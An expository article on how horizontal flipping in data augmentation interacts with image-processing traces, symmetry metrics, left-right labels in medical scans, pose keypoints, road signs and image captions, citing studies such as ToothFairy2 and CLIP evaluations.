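Many digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel. A grid of filters called a Bayer pattern covers the sensor, in which columns of green and blue filters alternate with columns of red and green ones. Demosaicing software estimates the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels (16 by 16 for colour, which it usually stores at half resolution) and simplifies the detail in each block. If the width isn't a multiple of 16, the incomplete blocks always lie along the right edge.

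Lin and colleagues tested whether such a process treats left and right alike by checking if it commutes with a flip, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. For an image x, a process J and a flip F, they calculate

E(x) = J(Fx) − F(Jx)

and average its size over all pixels. If the result is zero for every image, J can't introduce any asymmetry, because it turns each mirror pair into another mirror pair. Images that were equally likely before processing stay equally likely afterwards. A result other than zero means that J may introduce asymmetry, and a flip classifier can show whether a network is able to detect it.

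Demosaicing commutes with a flip when the image has an odd width, because the centre line then runs through the middle of a column and the mirrored filter pattern matches the original. JPEG compression commutes with a flip only when the width is a multiple of 16. Multiples of 16 are even, so the two processes together never commute with a flip.

To confirm this, the researchers generated images of random noise, in which an image and its mirror image are equally likely. They processed the images and trained a new flip classifier for each combination of width and process.

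| Process | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Chance | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| JPEG compression | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Chance |
| Both | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

Flip classifiers could thus detect mirroring almost perfectly in images that contained no objects, people or text.

Random cropping removes some of these traces. A mirrored Bayer pattern looks like the original pattern shifted by one column, and a random crop hides the shift because it can begin at any column. The same applies to the JPEG grid. But a crop moves the Bayer pattern and the JPEG grid together, so it can't hide a change in their relative position. If every JPEG block in the original begins with a green-and-blue column and ends with a red-and-green one, every block in the mirrored copy begins with a red-and-green column.

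The noise experiments also matched the theory here. The researchers cut random 512-pixel squares from larger noise images, avoiding the edges. The flip classifier did no better than chance after demosaicing alone or JPEG compression alone, but it reached 100% accuracy after both.

These traces inflate the measurement because the classifier can score well by detecting how a file was processed, which may have nothing to do with the scene. The network trained on resized Instagram photographs scored 12 points higher on Instagram than the one trained on cropped photographs, but on Flickr it scored 57% and the cropped version 59%. One would expect this if much of the first network's lead came from traces specific to Instagram's files. The 80% for cropped photographs may also be too high, because some of that network's clusters focused on sharp edges, which made the researchers suspect that it still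 used low-level traces. Starting from a network that already recognised objects helped limit the problem, since networks trained from scratch always picked up such traces.

Real cameras and photo apps perform many more operations than the two in the noise experiments, so a trace that is perfectly detectable in noise could be weaker in an ordinary photograph. Developers can test their own pipeline by adding the mirror image of each picture to a set of images, passing the whole set through the usual processing, and training a flip classifier on the result. Because the set was symmetric before processing, any accuracy above 50% on new images must come from the processing.

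The same analysis extends to other transformations. Lin and colleagues use it to explain why networks trained to predict the relative positions of image patches had relied on colour fringes from the camera lens, which vary across the picture. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) offers further evidence that orientation affects low-level traces. A network trained to identify which of 27 cameras had taken a picture from patches 64 pixels wide was 94.1% accurate on images in their stored orientation, but its accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers rotated the test images by a quarter-turn. Training on rotated patches removed this weakness and lowered accuracy on images in their stored orientation only to 93.2%. Both versions of the experiment tested rotation, so they don't show how strong mirror-sensitive traces are in real photographs.

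### Follow-up studies on eye images

No one seems to have independently repeated the Instagram and face experiments. The closest later work is in eye medicine, where researchers had often assumed that a mirrored left eye looks like a right eye. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetry between right and left fundus images identified using convolutional neural networks*, tested this assumption with 98,038 photographs of the fundus, the inner back surface of the eye, from a South Korean hospital. They flipped the left-eye photographs and trained networks to tell them from unflipped right-eye ones. With equal numbers of left and right eyes, this is essentially a flip classifier's task, because an image laid out like a right eye is either a real right eye or a mirrored left one.

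The best network had an accuracy of 99.91%. On a second collection of 8,000 photographs, taken at several Chinese hospitals with different cameras, a network of the same type reached 91.1%. The heatmaps highlighted the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision, but no one had described a difference there that could explain such accuracy.

The researchers' controls make a fault in the flipping software unlikely. Flipping the right-eye photographs instead of the left-eye ones gave almost the same accuracy, and a network couldn't separate two random groups of left-eye photographs when both were flipped. The controls don't rule out camera or JPEG traces, because every successful comparison was between original and mirrored images. The researchers argue that file-format traces would affect the whole picture equally and so wouldn't produce a heatmap centred on the macula.

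Kang, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images*, that the position of the light source and sensor could also have affected the photographs. They therefore turned to optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to produce cross-sections of the retina, and saved the scans without lossy compression. Three networks distinguished right eyes from mirrored left eyes with accuracies between 88.2% and 92.7%. A network also distinguished unflipped vertical cross-sections of the two eyes with 86.6% accuracy, although these should look alike without any mirroring.

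That result makes flip-sensitive file traces an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, though all the scans came from one device at one hospital. The split between training and test sets may be another weakness. Kang and colleagues describe dividing the 129,546 scans by image, not by patient, and the 9,274 patients had about 14 scans each. If scans of the same eye ended up in both sets, the network could have memorised individual eyes and which side each was on. Their control, a random division of right-eye scans into two groups, wouldn't reveal this, because scans of one eye could fall into either group.

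### A general test for any transformation

Lawrence and colleagues, whose rotation experiments appeared in the previous section, propose a version of the classifier test that works for any group of transformations. Their metric, m, compares the original data with randomly transformed data.

1. Divide the training images at random into two equal halves, and do the same with the test images.
2. Leave one half unchanged and label it 0.
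3. Apply a randomly chosen transformation to each image in the other half and label it 1.
4. Train a small network to predict these labels on the training images. Its accuracy on the test images is m.

If the data are already symmetric, m is about 50%. Its maximum depends on the number of transformations, because a randomly chosen transformation sometimes leaves the image unchanged. With quarter-turns, one in four transformed images is rotated by 0°. If all the originals are upright, even an ideal classifier mistakes these images for originals. They make up an eighth of the test set, so m can't exceed 87.5%. For a group of |G| transformations, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2|G|), and for rotations by any angle it is 100%.

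Between these extremes, the ideal score depends on how unevenly the data are spread over each orbit. For a single orbit of r images with probabilities θ₁ to θᵣ, Lawrence and colleagues derive

m = 1 − ½ Σ min( 1/r, θᵢ ).

If a digit appears equally often in two of its four orientations and never in the other two, the formula gives 75%. It gives 50% for perfect symmetry and 87.5% for a single fixed orientation.

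The metric was 86.9% on MNIST digits with quarter-turns, close to the ceiling, and 93.9% on the aligned 3D objects of ModelNet40 with rotations by any angle. It also responded correctly when part of a dataset was rotated, and network size made little difference. In theory, a more flexible network can detect subtler asymmetries but is more likely to overfit, so the test images must stay separate from the training images.

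The score also depends on how much of each object the classifier is given. For ModelNet40, the researchers repeated the test on small groups of neighbouring points, and m was 55.6% with 10 points, 81.5% with 100, and 96.6% with all 1,024. An object can have an obvious upright position even though its small parts occur at almost every angle. So even when whole images score high, the edges and textures within them may be less asymmetric.

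### Converting between the flip classifier and m

The flip classifier and m give different numbers for the same data because the flip classifier compares the originals with a set in which every image is mirrored, while m compares them with a set in which only half are. For example, the two images in a mirror pair might have probabilities a and b in the original data, where a ≥ b and a + b = 1.

| Image | Share among originals | Share among mirrored images | Share among randomly flipped images |
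|---|---|---|---|
| More common member | a | b | ½ |
| Less common member | b | a | ½ |

In both tests the ideal classifier says "original" for the more common member and gives the other answer for the less common one. The flip classifier is then right for a share a of the originals and a share a of the mirrored images, so A = a. In the other test, the classifier is right for a share a of the originals but only half of the randomly flipped images. The average is

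m = ½ (a + ½) = ½ + ½ (a − ½).

Averaging over all pairs, weighted by how common they are, gives the same relation for a whole dataset:

m − 0.5 = ½ (A − 0.5).

A flip-classifier accuracy of 80%, as on the cropped Instagram photographs, therefore corresponds to m = 65%, and the 74% accuracy without text corresponds to m = 62%. A perfect flip classifier corresponds to m = 75%, which matches the ceiling formula for a group of two transformations (doing nothing and flipping). An m of 70% would thus be modest for rotations by any angle but very high for flips.

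The conversion is exact only for ideal classifiers. Training a network to measure m is harder because half the images labelled as transformed are unflipped and aren't identified as such. With limited data, the network may score lower than the conversion predicts.

### Whether orientation predicts the label

The flip classifier and m don't use the task's labels, so they can't show whether an asymmetry is useful. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a second metric, t, which measures how well an image's orientation alone predicts the correct answer.

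To calculate t, a small equivariant network with random, untrained weights first assigns an orientation to each input. A second network sees only this orientation and learns to predict the label. The researchers then repeat the exercise after randomly rotating every input, with the labels adjusted where necessary, which removes any useful link between the usual orientation and the label. The metric is the ratio of the two prediction errors:

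t = error with random rotation / error with the original orientation.

For tasks scored by accuracy, the measure is the original accuracy divided by the accuracy after random rotation. A ratio near 1 means that the usual orientation gives little information about the label, and a larger ratio means that it gives more.

In ModelNet40, orientation alone was enough to identify the category of 12.5% of objects, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so t was 1.41. The table lists both metrics alongside the effect of augmentation on test data in the original orientation.

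| Dataset and task | m | t | Effect of training on rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, object category | 93.9% | 1.41 | Less accurate |
| QM7b molecules, dipole moment | 89.7% | 1.03 | More accurate |
| QM9 molecules, size of dipole moment | 98.3% | 1.02 | More accurate |

The QM9 molecules had the strongest preferred orientations of the three, but augmentation still helped. The one task that suffered also had the highest t, at 3.54. It used the version of QM7b aligned by dipole moment, on which the ordinary network had beaten the equivariant one.

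Lawrence and colleagues turn these results into a flowchart for tasks whose correct answers follow the symmetry, using m and t to indicate what to expect from augmentation and from networks with built-in symmetry. A low m means the data are already close to symmetric, which is when most theory predicts a benefit. If both metrics are high, augmentation is likely to discard useful information. If m is high but t is near 1, augmentation may well help, as it did for the molecules.

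The researchers haven't established a value of t above which augmentation becomes harmful, and the evidence comes from only a few datasets. The metric can also be sensitive to the choice of network. Flips give the metric very little information, because an image has only two possible orientations and a single left-or-right answer can't identify one of many categories.

### High scores without harm, and harm without high scores

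A high flip-classifier score does not show that flipping will damage a model. Backwards lettering reveals that a street photograph has been mirrored, but a system that counts pedestrians doesn't have to read it. Lin and colleagues measured only the asymmetry of their photographs and didn't train any other model with and without flips, so their 80% score can't be used to predict how much accuracy a model would lose from flipping.

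The score doesn't reliably rank categories within a dataset by their risk from augmentation either. Lawrence and colleagues calculated m separately for each ModelNet40 category and found no trend between a category's score and the effect of augmentation on its accuracy.

Mirroring can be useful even when it is easy to detect. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a network trained to predict a person's sex from fundus photographs. The network's accuracy improved when the researchers mirrored every right-eye photograph to resemble a left eye, even though a network like those of Kang and colleagues might have detected the mirroring almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that having each part of the retina in nearly the same place in every image helped. Random flips would have put those parts on either side, so the result supports a fixed flip that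 aligns the images rather than ordinary flip augmentation.

A low score does not guarantee that flipping is safe. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of "keep left" signs and their exact mirror images, "keep right". Flipping every image leaves the dataset statistically unchanged, so no flip classifier can do better than 50%, and m is also 50%. But if half the images were flipped without changing their labels, the trained model would do no better than chance, for the same reason as in the earlier road-sign example. Both tests use only the images, so someone still has to check that the label rule is correct.

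## Left and right in anatomy, body joints and road signs

Some labels name a side, such as "left kidney", "right wrist" or "keep left". A developer who flips these images can leave the label unchanged or swap it for its counterpart. The developer can also choose not to flip them. Leaving the label unchanged puts wrong labels into the training set, as with the mirrored arrow signs earlier. Swapping relabels a mirrored left kidney as a right kidney, which is correct if the mirrored scene could occur when the model is in use. If it couldn't, or if the label has no counterpart, the safest choice is not to flip.

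Mirroring a scan usually leaves the class names unchanged unless someone changes them. Training software stores each class as a number, so the outline of the left kidney moves but keeps its number.

### How medical models come to confuse the sides

nnU-Net's default mirroring acts on each of the three spatial axes with probability 0.5, so a scan appears in eight equally common orientations. In four of them, left and right have changed places.

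A network can still produce the expected label if something else in the picture shows that it was flipped. *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* (Isensee, Kirchhoff et al., 2024) argues that default mirroring is usually harmless because the network can use the placement of the organs to tell left from right. For example, the spleen normally lies on the left and most of the liver on the right. A network can learn that the "left" kidney is the one on the spleen's side, a rule that fits both the original scans and the mirrored ones. The rule fails for people with situs inversus, a rare condition in which the internal organs are mirrored. Their spleen is on the right, so the network would label their right kidney as the left one.

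These cues are not always enough, even in the torso. *TotalSegmentator* (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, 2022) trained nnU-Net to outline 104 structures in CT scans, including kidneys, hip bones and individual ribs. It removed mirroring because the model otherwise couldn't distinguish left structures from right ones. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did the same for its 80-structure model, for the same reason. *TotalVibeSegmentator* (Graf, Platzek and colleagues, 2024) turned off random flipping for its 71-structure MRI model, citing earlier reports of the problem.

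One likely reason is that nnU-Net processes a large scan in patches. A patch 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide covers about 19 cm at TotalSegmentator's resolution of 1.5 mm. Around the hip, a patch of that size may contain no heart, liver or spleen, and the left and right hip bones are nearly mirror images.

None of these three papers gives scores with and without mirroring, so they report the problem without measuring it. They also aren't fully independent, because Wasserthal worked on the MRI version too and Graf's group was responding to what others had found.

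By default, nnU-Net also mirrors images at test time and averages the predictions. Anyone who removes a mirroring axis from training should remove it from this step too, because a network that distinguishes left from right by position will swap the left and right labels in the mirrored copy, and the average will mix correct and swapped labels.

### A controlled comparison on jaw scans

The clearest measurement comes from ToothFairy2, a 2024 competition that Isensee and colleagues won. The task was to outline 42 kinds of structure in cone-beam CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the jaw. The organisers released 480 annotated scans and, according to *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025), kept 50 scans from a different institution for the final test.

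The model had to label each tooth with the two-digit number dentists use. The first digit gives the quarter of the mouth (1 for upper right, 2 for upper left, 3 for lower left, 4 for lower right), and the second gives the tooth's position, counting outwards from the middle. The two upper front teeth are 11 and 21. They look almost like mirror images, and little else in a jaw scan shows which is which.

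The competition used two measures. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the set of voxels that the model assigns to a structure and B is the set that the human annotators assigned to it. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Naming the wrong side is very costly. If a model traces tooth 11 perfectly but calls it 21, and does the reverse for tooth 21, both teeth score 0. If it gives half of each tooth the correct number and half the other number, and the teeth are the same size, both score 0.5.

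The other measure, HD95, compares boundaries. It takes the distance from every point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other, and vice versa. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance. HD95 uses the 95th percentile instead, so a few extreme points don't determine the score. Lower values are better. A piece of tooth 11 labelled as 21 can raise HD95 even if the rest of the outline is accurate.

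Isensee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 480 scans into five parts and testing each part with a network trained on the other four. They paid particular attention to 63 scans with the same full view as the competition's test scans, because many of the others cut off some teeth at the edge.

| Training setup | Dice, 63 full-view scans | HD95, 63 full-view scans | Dice, all 480 scans | HD95, all 480 scans |
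|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with mirroring on all axes | 0.7445 | 24.99 | 0.8211 | 22.14 |
| No left-right mirroring | 0.9083 | 9.76 | 0.8610 | 17.42 |
| No left-right mirroring, longer training, larger patches | 0.9098 | 10.14 | 0.8686 | 16.73 |
| No mirroring at all, longer training, larger patches | 0.8938 | 12.62 | 0.8622 | 17.53 |

The first two setups differ only in left-right mirroring. Removing it raised Dice by 0.164 on the full-view scans and cut HD95 by more than half. Comparing the last two setups shows that also removing top-bottom and front-back mirroring lowered Dice by 0.016. Isensee and colleagues suggest that jaw scans contain enough cues for a network to learn from copies mirrored along those two axes, and that removing those copies made the training data less varied.

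Front-back mirroring is harmless even though, like any single reflection, it turns a jaw into its mirror image. It leaves the patient's left teeth on the same side of the image, so the network can still use position to tell left from right. A left-right flip removes this cue.

The gain from removing left-right mirroring is too large to dismiss as chance variation between training runs. The 0.016 difference is less certain because the paper reports only one cross-validation for each setup. Extending training from 1,000 to 1,500 epochs, with all else equal, changed Dice on the full-view scans by only 0.002, a rough indication of how stable the scores are.

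The scoring rules could have exaggerated the main effect. A missing tooth scored a Dice of 1 if the model correctly left it out, but 0 if the model gave that tooth's number to a few stray voxels. Isensee and colleagues therefore tested a clean-up step that deleted small predicted fragments. It raised the default model's Dice on the full-view scans only to 0.7808, compared with 0.9302 for the model without left-right mirroring. This suggests that small fragments explain little of the gap, although the researchers chose the size limits on the same scans and warn that the cleaned-up scores may be optimistic.

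The gain was much smaller on the other scans. Dice rose by 0.040 over all 480 scans. If the overall score is a simple average, the increase on the 417 scans without the full view was only about 0.02. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 0.164 gain applies to one kind of jaw scan, so it can't be used as an estimate for medical images in general.

Isensee and colleagues didn't report a run that mirrored the images and also swapped the tooth numbers, so that tooth 11 became 21. A mirrored jaw still looks plausible, so swapping the numbers might have kept the extra variety from mirroring without the wrong labels.

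### Why swapped names don't make a mirrored torso normal

Swapping left and right labels is less suitable for the torso. If the software mirrors a scan and exchanges "left kidney" with "right kidney", the labels are correct for the mirrored body, but its heart is on the right and its liver on the left, as in situs inversus. The symmetry is no longer incorrect in the sense of Wang and colleagues, but it is still extrinsic for almost every patient. Training on such images could still help, as the tilted pictures of ducks did, but half the training data would show an arrangement that is very rare in real scans.

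The swap also needs a rule for each class. Wasserthal and colleagues list a middle lobe only for the right lung, because the left lung normally has only two lobes. A mirrored scan shows a middle lobe on the left, for which their model has no class. Swapping "left ventricle" and "right ventricle" after a flip would make correct labels wrong. The left ventricle is the thick-walled chamber that pumps blood to the body, and doctors still call it the left ventricle in a person whose heart is mirrored.

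Heart models often keep mirroring. The chambers differ in shape and in the vessels attached to them, so a network can identify them without relying on which side they are on. *Two-Stage nnU-Net for Automatic Multi-class Bi-Atrial Segmentation from LGE-MRIs* (2025) describes a model trained with mirroring that separates the left atrium from the right. *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025) used nnU-Net for comparison, with mirroring only along "anatomically appropriate axes".

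Flips can be unhelpful for heart images. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) tested horizontal and vertical flips on a heart ultrasound dataset. Both improved a model that judged image quality, but neither improved a model that outlined regions of the heart. The researchers suggest that flips produce anatomically incorrect images, which would matter more for outlining, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

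### Mirroring in other recent models

Developers of other models for paired structures have also avoided mirroring. The circle of Willis is a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, most of which come in left and right pairs. *Topology-Aware Exploration of Circle of Willis for CTA and MRA* (2024) kept the rest of nnU-Net's augmentation but dropped mirroring so that the model wouldn't confuse the symmetrical classes. *Topology-Constrained Quantized nnUNet for Efficient and Anatomically Accurate 3D Tooth Segmentation* (2026) trained a model for 32 tooth classes with rotations of up to 15 degrees, rescaling and elastic deformation. It doesn't list mirroring among its augmentations and gives no reason.

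Mirroring remains common where the label doesn't name a side. *Spatial Atlas-Informed Loss Ensembles for Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT Metastasis Segmentation* (2026) kept nnU-Net's default mirroring for a task where the label is the same on both sides of the body. Some versions of the model also used an anatomical atlas, a map aligned with each patient, during training. The researchers mirrored the atlas together with the scan, because otherwise it would have lined up with the wrong part of the body.

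In brain scans, flips along axes other than left-right can be the harmful ones. *SynthSeg* (2021), which presents a method for outlining brain structures, also trained an nnU-Net for comparison. Restricting the nnU-Net's flips to the left-right axis improved Dice on the paper's validation set by 0.09 over flips in any direction. Both versions included left-right flips, so the improvement came from removing flips along the other two axes. A brain still looks ordinary when flipped left to right, but not when flipped top to bottom. On jaw scans, by contrast, top-bottom and front-back flips together gave a small benefit.

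Exchanging labels after a flip can't help with animal markings. Software that recognises individual jaguars or cows uses their coat patterns, which differ between the two flanks. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) points out that a flipped photograph of a jaguar's left flank doesn't show its right flank, even though the animal's identity stays the same. Training with flips may therefore teach a model to treat the two sides as equivalent.

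Flipped images of cows are anatomically impossible, but training on them did no measurable harm in the one experiment that tested this. *MOO* (2026) measured how well models trained on one flank recognised cows from either side, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how highly a search ranks the correct matches. A model trained on left flanks scored 0.99 on left flanks with or without flips, and flips raised its score on right flanks from 0.96 to 0.99.

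### Swapping the joints of a body

Pose estimation software locates a person's joints and other landmarks, called keypoints. The widely used COCO dataset marks 17 of them: the nose, and the left and right eye, ear, shoulder, elbow, wrist, hip, knee and ankle. "Left" means the person's own left. When the software flips an image, it therefore has to mirror the position of every keypoint and swap the names within each of the eight pairs, while the nose keeps its name. In an image 192 pixels wide, a left wrist in column 100 becomes a right wrist in column 91.

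Swapping the left and right joint labels after a flip works well because a mirrored person usually looks plausible. Flipping changes how common some poses are, since it turns right-handed writers into left-handed ones, but every label is still correct.

Mirroring a person's movement takes more care when the person is holding an object. *COSMI* (2026), a method for generating human motion with several objects, mirrors a recorded movement by reflecting the body and swapping its left and right joints. Reflecting the object's position in the room breaks its contact with the hand, because the digital body isn't perfectly symmetrical and the mirrored hand ends up slightly away from the reflected object. Reflecting the object's position relative to the hand keeps the contact but replaces the object with its mirror image. COSMI instead keeps the original object and searches for the rotation and shift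 that bring it closest to its mirror image. The match is exact only for symmetrical objects, so a plain mug would work better than a pair of scissors.

Robots with two arms need a similar exchange. *REKI* (2026) trains a system to control robots from camera images and written instructions, and mirrors half the samples in several of its training runs. It flips the images, reflects the robot's state and movements, and swaps the two arms along with their wrist cameras. It also begins the instruction for each mirrored sample with a tag that marks the sample as mirrored. In principle, a network can use this tag to learn from mirrored samples without treating them as being as likely in the real world as the originals.

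### Misaligned pixels in flip testing

Pose estimation also uses flips after training, in a form of test-time augmentation called flip testing. For each joint, the network produces a heatmap, a small grid whose highest value marks the joint's likely position. The software runs the network on the image and its mirror image, flips the second set of heatmaps back, swaps the left and right joints, and averages the two sets. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the two sets often don't line up, even when all the joint names are correct.

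The error comes from the conversion between image pixels and heatmap pixels. Suppose the image is 192 pixels wide, the heatmap is 48, and the software divides positions by 4. A joint in column 100 belongs at position 25 on the heatmap. In the mirrored image the joint is in column 91, which corresponds to 22.75. Flipping the heatmap back gives 47 − 22.75 = 24.25. The two estimates differ by 0.75 heatmap pixels, or 3 pixels in the original image, although the network made no mistake. In general, if the image is s times as wide as the heatmap, the gap is

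(s − 1) / s heatmap pixels.

A common workaround was to shift the flipped heatmap by one whole pixel. This leaves a gap of 1/s heatmap pixels, or 0.25 in the example. Huang and colleagues removed the gap by measuring width as the distance between the centres of the first and last pixels. The image is then 191 units wide and the heatmap 47, so the conversion factor is 47/191. The joint in column 100 maps to 24.61, and its mirrored counterpart also lands at 24.61 after being flipped back.

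### Which road signs survive a flip

Road signs require all three treatments within one dataset. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains photographs of signs in 43 classes. The table groups the classes by how a flip affects the sign's design.

| Result of a flip | Number of classes | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 10 | Priority at the next junction, priority road, give way, no vehicles, no entry, general danger, uneven road, traffic lights, snow or ice, ahead only |
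| Partner class | 8 | Left and right versions of bend, turn ahead, straight on or turn, and keep to one side |
| A real German sign without a class of its own | 2 | Double bend, road narrows on the right |
| Same meaning, but the picture faces the other way | 7 | No lorries, slippery road, roadworks, pedestrians, children, cyclists, wild animals |
| No valid German sign | 16 | Eight speed limits, end of the 80 km/h limit, stop, two overtaking bans and the signs that end them, end of all restrictions, roundabout |

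When mirrored, the ten signs in the first row can keep their labels, and the eight in the second need to swap labels. A double bend that starts to the left becomes one that starts to the right, and a road that narrows on the right becomes one that narrows on the left. Germany uses both versions of these two signs, but the benchmark has no class for the mirrored versions.

The seven signs with reversed pictures are less clear-cut. A flipped deer sign still warns of deer, and Germany uses mirrored versions of some of these signs on the left side of the road, so keeping the label is reasonable, though the mirrored design may be rare.

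In the last row, flipping reverses the numbers on speed limit signs and the letters on stop signs. It also swaps the two vehicles on a no-overtaking sign and makes the arrows on the roundabout sign run clockwise, as in countries with left-hand traffic. The diagonal lines on the "end of all restrictions" sign slope the wrong way after a flip, although a 180-degree rotation would leave them unchanged.

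The choice of treatment is especially important for "keep right" and "keep left" signs because the benchmark's training set has 2,070 images of the first and only 300 of the second. By the rule derived earlier for mirrored arrows, flipping with unchanged labels at q = 0.5 would train a classifier to label both signs "keep right", unless it could detect the flip. With swapped labels, the same flips would turn the 2,070 "keep right" images into new "keep left" examples.

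## Left and right in captions and generated images

Flipping an image can make its caption false. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, its mirror image shows the cup on the right, so the caption "the cup left of the plate" no longer fits. Many other captions, such as "a cup and a plate on a table", fit both versions.

If the software flips half the images without changing their captions, "the cup left of the plate" appears equally often with the cup on the left and with the cup on the right. As with the mirrored road signs earlier, a model can't learn from these pairs which side "left of" refers to.

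### Rewriting captions after a flip

The simplest fix is to swap the words "left" and "right" whenever the image is flipped. This works for the cup and for "a man waving his left hand", but it fails when the words have other meanings, as when "the train has left the station" becomes "the train has right the station". Replacing only whole words misses "leftmost", while replacing the letters wherever they appear turns "bright" into "bleft". Swapping also can't correct captions that depend on the side without naming it, such as "a clock showing three o'clock", because the flipped clock seems to show nine.

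Yi, Uzkent and colleagues (2023), in *Augment the Pairs*, tested two more careful rules for phrase grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. THflip skips the flip if the caption contains "left" or "right". THflip+ rewrites the caption to match the flipped image, using a list of keywords that includes variants such as "leftmost" and "upper-left". Read literally, their description means that THflip+ flips only images whose captions contain a listed word.

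The table shows results for MDETR, an existing grounding model, with each rule added separately. It gives average precision (AP), a score out of 100 for how well the predicted boxes match the correct ones. For RefCOCO, a collection of phrases that each pick out one object, it gives the percentage of phrases for which the model's top-ranked box was correct.

| Flips in training | Flickr30k, AP | Referring expressions, AP | GQA, AP | RefCOCO, top box correct |
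|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.3 | 19.6 | 60.7% |
| THflip (skip) | 34.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 59.7% |
| THflip+ (rewrite) | 34.8 | 34.0 | 21.4 | 69.9% |

Rewriting helped most with referring expressions, the main source of the keyword list, and did about as well as skipping on other tasks. Its advantage on referring expressions shrank from 5.7 points to 1.2 when Yi and colleagues combined the flips with their other augmentations. The scores show the benefit of handling captions correctly, but not how much harm false captions would do, because Yi and colleagues didn't test flips with unchanged captions.

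A skip rule can also greatly reduce variety. The same researchers skipped colour changes for captions that mention a colour, which made up about 49% of the captions in their training data.

### How image-text training code handles flips

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, whose design many image-text models follow. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It has two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. The inner product of the two embeddings scores how well the image and caption match. Training raises this score for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the same batch.

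Training code for such models handles flips differently. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) used open_clip, an open-source version of CLIP, to train a CLIP model for comparison on 118,000 COCO photographs, flipping images at random and swapping "left" and "right" in the captions. The open_clip augmentation settings listed on the documentation page *AugmentationCfg* include random crops, colour changes, greyscale and erased patches, but no flips. The CLIP part of *SLIP* (2021) used random crops covering 50% to 100% of each image.

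A more recent method, *RePercENT* (2026), flips images horizontally and vertically with probability 0.95 when it prepares augmented copies. It varies the text only in formatting and other neutral ways, so if a horizontal flip made the word "left" wrong, the error would remain. Its data include figurative language, for which left and right may seldom matter.

### Whether flips explain left-right confusion

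Image-text models are often poor at spatial relations. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) photographed pairs of household objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. They tested 18 models on choosing the correct caption from four. The best model was right 47.8% of the time and one version of CLIP was right 31.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People scored 100% on a sample.

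Random crops appear to have been the only augmentation in the original CLIP's training. If so, flips can't have caused that model's confusion between left and right, although training on flipped images with unchanged captions would teach the same confusion.

Left-right flips can't explain errors with vertical relations, because a flip doesn't change which object is on top. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten public CLIP-style encoders on searches through 118,287 photographs. It compared each correct photograph with others that contained the same kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The encoders ranked the correct one higher 51% to 53% of the time for left and right, and 50% to 53% of the time for above and below. In a different set of photographs, some encoders did better with "on" and "under" than with left and right, but those relations are easier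 to guess because objects have usual positions, such as a mug on a table.

Models that were apparently trained without flips also confuse left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images, using open_clip's defaults for any settings they didn't list. On average, these models chose correctly between left and right 50.0% of the time, and their accuracy didn't improve as more captions stated a true spatial relation.

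Kamath and colleagues offer other explanations based on LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. Only about 0.2% of its captions contained common spatial prepositions. Some captions used "left" from the viewer's perspective and others from that of a person in the picture, and many relations could be guessed without the image. However, further training on captions with prepositions didn't greatly improve results. The 24 models also failed when every caption stated a relation, so the rarity of such captions can't be the whole explanation either.

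Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also found a problem in the text encoder of the public models. Its embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.972 to 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The two words occur in almost the same contexts, so training does little to separate their embeddings.

Flipping images without correcting their captions could still make the confusion worse in a particular model. Not every newer system shares the near-chance accuracy of CLIP-style matching. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that generate written answers, and those run on the full set of spatial-relation questions scored between 71% and 85%. These questions covered several directions, so the scores don't measure left and right separately.

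### What a flip changes in an embedding

An encoder can score at chance because it has discarded left and right, or because captions can't reach the information it retains. To distinguish these possibilities, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou split each image embedding into two parts. If z(I) is the embedding of image I and FI is the flipped image, the parts are

z⁺ = ½ [ z(I) + z(FI) ] and z⁻ = ½ [ z(I) − z(FI) ].

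Flipping the image leaves z⁺ unchanged and reverses the sign of z⁻. If t is the embedding of a caption, the difference between its scores for the image and the mirror image is

⟨z(I), t⟩ − ⟨z(FI), t⟩ = 2⟨z⁻, t⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Only z⁻ can therefore help a caption distinguish the two. Anyone who averages the embeddings of an image and its flipped copy, as test-time augmentation might, keeps z⁺ and deletes z⁻ entirely.

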